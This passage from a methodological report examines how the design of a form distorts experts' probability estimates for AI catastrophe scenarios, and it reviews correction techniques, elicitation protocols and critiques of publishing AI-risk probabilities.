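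But coherent numbers can be worthless, since any four numbers that add up to 100% pass the test. A form that rescales the entries automatically makes the test useless, because it corrects the total without changing the author's judgement.

To test the response to evidence, an assessor can give the same estimator two versions of a briefing that differ in one important fact. The sizes of the changes have to fit together as well:

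P(scenario) = P(evidence) × P(scenario given evidence) + P(no evidence) × P(scenario given no evidence)

Suppose an author assigns a 10% probability to a pause in AI development and a 30% probability to a serious AI incident, and would raise the pause estimate to 25% after an incident. If no incident occurs, the pause estimate must then fall to about 3.6%. An author who would leave it at 10% has not thought through what the evidence implies. This test would identify authors who enter the usual number whatever the briefing contains. It would miss estimates that rise and fall at the right times but are always far too high or too low. Language models in particular may also react to alarming words instead of facts, so the assessor should include a version of the briefing that changes only the tone.

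Changing the form is the most direct test of a template's effect. Suppose three risks get 25%, 28% and 30% in a form with four rows, and 12%, 14% and 15% in a form with eight. Each estimate changes by at least 13 points between forms, while estimates within a form differ by five at most. A reader should then ignore the level of the numbers but could still use their order, which is the same in both forms. Stability is less informative than instability, because an author who writes 20% for everything would also give stable estimates, as would a model that has memorised a published figure. Some instability is also legitimate if specialists wrote one of the lists.

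Agreement is weak evidence of accuracy if the estimators share a form or a model, and even people with different backgrounds can share an error. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts agreed that the mathematical olympiad result was unlikely, and both were wrong. A better test would give each group a different form and different source material. If one group answered in odds, another in percentages and a third split the scenario into steps, a shared template could no longer explain similar answers, though a shared assumption about AI still could.

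## Trials of better elicitation methods, and the case for leaving probabilities out

If a comparison shows that a form has shifted an estimate, an assessor can sometimes use that comparison to correct it. Other methods are meant to prevent the distortion by changing the order in which experts see the questions and one another's answers. Most trials of these methods used questions with known answers, so how well they would work on AI catastrophes is partly a guess.

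### One scenario in two lists

The most direct correction is to ask about a scenario twice, once in a long list and once as a yes-or-no question. If the only distortion is a constant pull towards equal shares (λ in the mixture formula), the two answers are enough to measure and remove it.

The second column of this invented table gives the probabilities that the evidence supports, and the analyst has a pull of 0.2. The equal share is 20% in the five-row form and 50% in a yes-or-no question.

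| Future up to 2040 | Supported by the evidence | Answer in a five-row form | Answer to a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments deliberately slow AI development | 10% | 12% | 18% |
| Progress continues and institutions adapt | 50% | 44% | 50% |
| AI systems escape human control | 5% | 8% | 14% |
| Progress stalls for technical reasons | 25% | 24% | 30% |
| One country or company uses AI to dominate the rest | 10% | 12% | 18% |
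| Total | 100% | 100% | 130% |

The assessor sees only the last two columns. For escape from control, the answers differ by 6 points and the equal shares by 30, so λ is 6/30, or 0.2. The pull therefore added 0.2 × 20, or 4 points, to the answer in the five-row form, and the evidence had a weight of 0.8. The corrected probability is

(8 − 4) / 0.8 = 5%

The same steps recover the other four probabilities.

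The result is exact only because the formula generated the answers. A real analyst would round them. Answers of 10% in the form and 15% to the yes-or-no question would give a corrected probability of 8%, while 5% and 15% would give −2.5%, which is impossible. Estimating λ from all the rows together is safer, because many of the rounding errors cancel in the totals. Equal shares would add up to 100% in the form and 250% across the five yes-or-no questions, a difference of 150 points. The analyst's answers add up to 100% and 130%, a difference of 30 points, so λ is 30/150, or 0.2 again. The extra 30 points could have another cause, though, such as a habit of agreeing with whatever outcome the question names.

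Suleymanov recovers beliefs from yes-or-no questions alone, using the power formula instead of the mixture. Reversing that formula for a yes-or-no question, with a weight of w, gives

believed odds = (reported odds)^(1/w)

The assessor finds the value of w that makes the recovered probabilities add up to 100%. For the yes-or-no answers in the invented table, w is about 0.70, and the recovered probability of escape from control is 7% instead of 5%. The five-row answers could in principle show which formula is right, since the power formula predicts 10% for escape there and the mixture formula predicts 8%, but an analyst who rounds to the nearest five percentage points would write 10% either way.

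Suleymanov tried the method on the Berkeley students' answers about ten coin tosses. The beliefs recovered from 11 yes-or-no questions were close to the true probabilities, except that they were too high for exactly five heads and for extreme results, both errors that psychologists already knew about. The recovered beliefs also matched the students' answers to other lists better than the true probabilities did, with a typical error of 1.4 rather than 3.1 percentage points for the list of 11 outcomes and 1.4 rather than 2.0 points for the list of five. This is encouraging, but it is not a pure test of prediction, because Suleymanov fitted a new weight to each list. An assessor who had used only the list of three outcomes, among which the students divided the probability almost evenly, would have learned almost nothing about their beliefs.

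Asking one person twice also makes the first answer a new anchor. An analyst who remembers writing 8% may repeat it, and the assessor would then wrongly conclude that the form had no effect. Prava and colleagues found that the amount of bias can depend on the order of the questions and on whether they share a page or screen. Assigning people at random to one form or the other avoids the problem, but then the assessor can correct only the group's average. Each run of a simulated panel can start with no memory of the last.

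### Subtracting one answer from another

Clemen and Ulu (2008) proposed a related correction in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, using a model with the same form as the mixture formula. The equal share is 50% in every yes-or-no question, so the pull toward it adds the same amount to every answer. Subtracting one answer from another removes that amount. Probabilities calculated this way add up properly, which is called *interior additivity*.

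For the invented scenarios, the assessor would ask about a growing group of outcomes:

| Yes-or-no question | Answer | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Will progress stall? | 30% | – |
| Will progress stall or AI escape control? | 34% | 4 points |
| Will either happen, or governments slow AI? | 42% | 8 points |
| Will any of these happen, or one country or company dominate? | 50% | 8 points |

Each increase is 80% of the probability that the evidence supports, so the ratios between the increases are correct even if the assessor doesn't yet know λ. Escape from control correctly comes out half as likely as a deliberate slowdown. It looked two thirds as likely in the five-row form and more than three quarters as likely in the separate yes-or-no questions.

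The direct yes-or-no answer for escape, 14%, then determines λ. It is 10 points above the 4-point increase. Those 10 points are the pull, λ × 50%, so λ is 0.2 and the corrected probability is 4%/0.8, or 5%.

Clemen and Ulu designed the method for quantities, where the questions sound more natural. For example, an analyst might judge the chance that next year's AI investment will be below one figure, then the chance that it will be below a higher one. Subtracting the first chance from the second gives the chance that investment will fall between the two figures. Clemen and Ulu report experiments that support the model, but call their evidence for the correction preliminary.

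This method is hard to apply to rare catastrophes because it calculates a small probability by subtracting one large probability from another. An analyst who rounds to the nearest 5% would write 30% and 35% for the first two questions. If escape were half as likely, the same analyst would write 30% both times, and the calculated probability of escape would be zero. People also sometimes rate "A or B" as less likely than one of the two alone (the disjunction fallacy), which would make the calculated probability negative.

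### Fixing the probability and asking for the threshold

A third option drops the list. The assessor names a probability and asks for the matching value, for example the number of deaths from AI-related incidents that next year's total has a 10% chance of exceeding. Partition dependence should have less effect because there are no rows to divide the probability among.

People asked to give values for fixed probabilities choose values too close to their best guess, as Tversky and Kahneman's experiment with 24 quantities showed. Abbas, Budescu and colleagues compared this method with its reverse in 2008 and found that people were slightly more accurate and consistent when the researchers fixed the values and asked for probabilities. A form that fixes the probabilities is therefore useful for comparison with one that asks for them, but a poor replacement for it. The fixed probabilities are also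 defaults, and an expert who answers only for 10%, 50% and 90% never has to think about a risk of one in a thousand.

### Private estimates and formal protocols

All these corrections assume that the experts have not already seen someone else's number. In a 2011 study, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 people to answer factual questions five times in a row, with or without seeing other people's answers. Among those who saw them, answers converged and confidence rose, but the group's collective estimate did not improve. Collecting private estimates first takes little effort. Each expert reads a briefing with no probabilities in it, writes down a number and the reasons for it, and only then sees what the others wrote. Experts may still anchor on their first number when they revise, but they will have chosen it before seeing anyone else's.

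Three well-known protocols build on this step. In the Sheffield framework, which the statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed, experts privately describe their uncertainty about a quantity, usually starting with the lowest and highest plausible values. A facilitator then shows the group everyone's answers and leads a discussion. Finally, the group agrees on the probability distribution that an impartial observer might hold after listening to them. There is less published evidence on the accuracy of this protocol than on the accuracy of the other two.

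One version of the Sheffield method has experts place chips in a row of bins to show how likely each range of values is. This brings back the defaults the protocol was supposed to control. The facilitator chooses the bins, so partition dependence can return, and with 20 chips the smallest nonzero probability an expert can express is 5%.

In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts give a lowest plausible value, a highest one, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies in the range. After discussion, they answer again in private, and the organisers average the second answers. Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol in 2018 with 76 participants in eight groups, who estimated 14 future quantities and events on the Great Barrier Reef. The groups' pooled estimates were almost always more accurate than individuals' estimates, and discussion improved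 both. The trial is good evidence for averaging and discussion, but weaker evidence on whether asking for the low and high values first makes a difference.

IDEA introduces a default when the organisers process the experts' answers. Because experts state different levels of confidence, the organisers usually stretch every range in proportion to a common level, such as 80%. Suppose an expert's best guess is 100 incidents, with a range of 30 to 300 and 50% confidence. Multiplying the distance from the best guess to each end of the range by 80/50 gives a new range of −12 to 420. The organisers have to cut this off at zero, and the width now comes from the stretching rule rather than the expert.

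Roger Cooke's method weights experts by their performance on test questions from their own field, for which the organisers know the true values or soon will. Experts usually give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each question. They get more weight if their ranges are narrow and contain the truth about as often as they should, and those with poor calibration can get none. In 2017, Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 such studies, using some of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to check them. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33. If the two were equally good, there would be about a 1 in 1,000 chance of a result that lopsided.

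Cooke's method has the strongest evidence of the three, but it depends on test questions that resemble the real one. For AI risk, these could cover test scores, revenue or cyberattacks. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on such questions was almost uncorrelated with views about long-run risk, so the method might give more weight to the wrong people. The organisers also choose the percentiles and the cut-off for zero weight, and these are defaults too.

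### Scenarios without numbers

Some organisations avoid these problems by publishing scenarios without probabilities. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, considered assigning likelihoods to its AI scenarios but decided against it. It wanted policymakers to think through each possibility and the decisions that could lead to it, instead of looking for the most likely one.

Leaving out probabilities did not remove every default. CFG's team started with nine yes-or-no factors, which make 512 combinations, and reduced them to about ten scenarios. The team says it set no fixed target, but it had expected about ten and wanted no more, to avoid overwhelming readers. It also left out futures in which powerful open models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because misuse mattered more for policy, not because those futures were unlikely. The scenarios still include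 numbers, such as a starting growth rate for the computing power used in the largest training run, which ranges from 2.5 times a year in the slowest scenario to 3.5 times in the fastest.

A more fundamental objection is that nobody can list everything that might go wrong. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those nobody has thought of yet. For a new drug, regulators know what liver damage looks like and need only estimate how often it will occur. With advanced AI, nobody has thought of some of the relevant events, and Carpenter and colleagues argue that probability then loses much of its meaning.

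This is a strong objection to scenario tables that claim to cover everything, but not to all probability estimates. "AI causes more than a million deaths by 2040" and "it does not" form a complete list, even if nobody can name all the routes to the first outcome. Adding a row for "anything else" also makes a list complete, but nobody knows how much probability to put there, and fault tree experiments suggest that people will put too little.

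Carpenter and colleagues also keep probabilities. They base their proposal on an exercise in which the US government asks insurers to estimate their losses from a detailed imaginary attack, such as a radioactive car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta. They propose that one team write AI catastrophes in similar detail and that experienced underwriters separately estimate the probability and cost of each, with the process repeated many times. Keeping the two groups independent should stop the underwriters from anchoring on a number that the writer had in mind. The paper supports the proposal with a mathematical model rather than a trial. Also, an event specified in this much detail is far less likely than the general kind of event it represents, so the underwriters' probabilities would not add up to the overall risk.

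### Too unreliable for policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, accept that people can give probabilities to unique events, but object to governments using these numbers to justify restrictive rules, such as limits on releasing open AI models. In their view, a government owes the people it restricts an explanation they could reasonably accept. An official could defend a probability with a record of similar events, a trusted theory, or the forecaster's past accuracy, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these exists for extinction from AI.

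They compare AI extinction with asteroid impacts. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones. AI extinction depends on technical progress and on how people govern it, and they argue that nobody has a comparable theory of either.

Their argument about past accuracy compares two imaginary forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never writes less than 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, an evaluator would need about a hundred million forecasts to tell the two forecasters apart reliably with a logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score. A form that allows only whole percentages imposes almost the same limit on its users, so ordinary scoring would not reveal the resulting errors.

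The huge figures depend on mixing rare events with common ones. An evaluator who looked only at 1% forecasts would need far fewer forecasts. If 300 independent events each had a 1% chance, the chance that none happened would be only about 5%. Insurers can collect such records for fires and floods, but nobody can for AI catastrophes, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the case that matters most.

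They also expect published estimates to become anchors. The 2022 tournament's medians are now public. If a future tournament again rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers, they could start from those medians and adjust only slightly. The range of forecasts might then narrow without any new evidence, and outsiders could mistake the narrowing for progress.

Even so, Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to explain the process and evidence behind every forecast, not to stop publishing. They praise the 2022 tournament for providing such an explanation. They think policymakers should ignore surveys that only report researchers' average answers, and should prefer policies that would help whether the risk is high or negligible.

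Their own conclusions are less cautious than this advice. They write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and a reader replies that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident about what would raise it. They also concentrate on reasons why forecasters might overestimate the risk, because they think people who want restrictions carry the burden of proof. That view of government is defensible, but it gives no reason to think that the true probability is low.

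### Lohn's partly seen die

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes a way to report ignorance separately. Suppose someone is about to roll a die after seeing only three of its six sides. One has a star and two are blank. Three different numbers describe the chance of a star:

- *Belief* is the strength of the evidence for a star. One side of six definitely has one, so it is 1/6, or 17%.
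- *Plausibility* is whatever the evidence does not rule out. Four sides could have a star, so it is 4/6, or 67%.
- *Probability*, judged from the sides already seen, is 1/3, or 33%.

Lohn writes such a judgement as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is certainty that the event will happen, N is certainty that it will not, and I is ignorance. The three add up to 1, and for the die they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C, plausibility is C + I, and probability is C/(C + N). The probability formula leaves out the unseen sides and gives 1/3, or 33%. Someone who gave each unseen side an even chance of a star would get 5/12, or 42%, so even here the probability depends on a convention.

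The triplets can reveal disagreements that a single number hides. In the Forecasting Research Institute's later exchange, the concerned group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same belief in catastrophe, 0.05%. The sceptics' triplet might be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then disagree only about how much evidence there is against catastrophe. Lohn thinks the groups' actual beliefs probably did differ, but nobody asked the extra question that would settle it.

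Combining experts is harder. Lohn takes two invented experts who are 15% and 20% confident of catastrophe, and shows how the result depends on what the analyst assumes about the rest of their confidence:

| The rest of each expert's confidence | Rule for combining | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 32% | 100% |
| All certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
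| All certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |
| Certainty, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster's | 7.8% | 58% |
| Certainty, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Yager's | 7.6% | 59% |
| The same, with both experts using the same evidence | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

When one expert's certainty contradicts the other's, Dempster's rule removes the conflict and rescales what is left, while Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance. Belief varies by a factor of ten across the table, although the experts' stated confidence never changes. Lohn calls this variety of results an important shortcoming.

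The 4.2% also depends on a hidden default. Dempster's rule gives less than either expert's figure because it treats any answer below 50% as evidence against catastrophe. Suppose instead that both experts started from a base rate of 1% and found separate evidence that took them to 15% and 20%. Their evidence would then point towards catastrophe, and the ordinary rules of probability would give

combined odds = (0.15/0.85) × (0.20/0.80) / (0.01/0.99) = 4.4

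or a probability of 81%. Anyone who combines experts in this way has to state the starting point.

No trial has compared triplets with ordinary probabilities for AI risk. Lohn admits that triplets could be less accurate, since analysts have more practice with probabilities, and says the main aim is clearer communication. The practical recommendation is that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence for the event is and how strong the evidence against it is. Those two questions would improve most scenario tables, even without the mathematics.

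### Decisions need a threshold

The main reply to people who would withhold probabilities is that decisions imply them anyway. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. Judged by expected cost, it is worth buying if

p × 0.5 × $1 trillion > $1 billion

which means a probability above 0.2%. Officials who reject the measure as poor value are acting as if the probability were lower, whether or not anyone writes it down. Policies that help at any level of risk avoid the question, but only if they cost almost nothing or bring other benefits.

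Officials may need to know only which side of a threshold the risk is on, which takes less precision than estimating its size. Even very unreliable numbers can therefore be good enough for some decisions. Suppose the threshold for some measure against AI catastrophe, as the 2022 tournament defined it, were also 0.2%. For 2030, the superforecasters' median of 0.01% would weigh against the measure, while the AI experts' 0.35% would support it. For 2050, the medians of 0.73% and 5% would both support it, despite differing by a factor of about seven.

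The officials also need to know what a forecaster assumed they would do when giving a probability. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out that AI risk, unlike asteroid risk, has no natural baseline in which nobody intervenes, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development. A single figure for "AI systems escape human control" therefore includes a guess about future safety work and regulation. To judge a policy, officials need one probability with the policy and one without it, and few scenario tables give both.

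Replacing numbers with words makes disagreement harder to see. In 1951, US intelligence analysts agreed to call a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ran from 20% to 80%. Numbers can be misunderstood too. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by describing a 15% chance of AI doom as optimistic, but the experts could at least see what she meant and object to it.

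Lohn's terms could cause the same confusion, because they are everyday words with technical meanings. One triplet Lohn suggests for the concerned group, [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], gives catastrophe a plausibility of 99.7%. Many readers would take that to mean catastrophe is nearly certain, though the same triplet gives it a probability of 25% and a belief of 0.1%.
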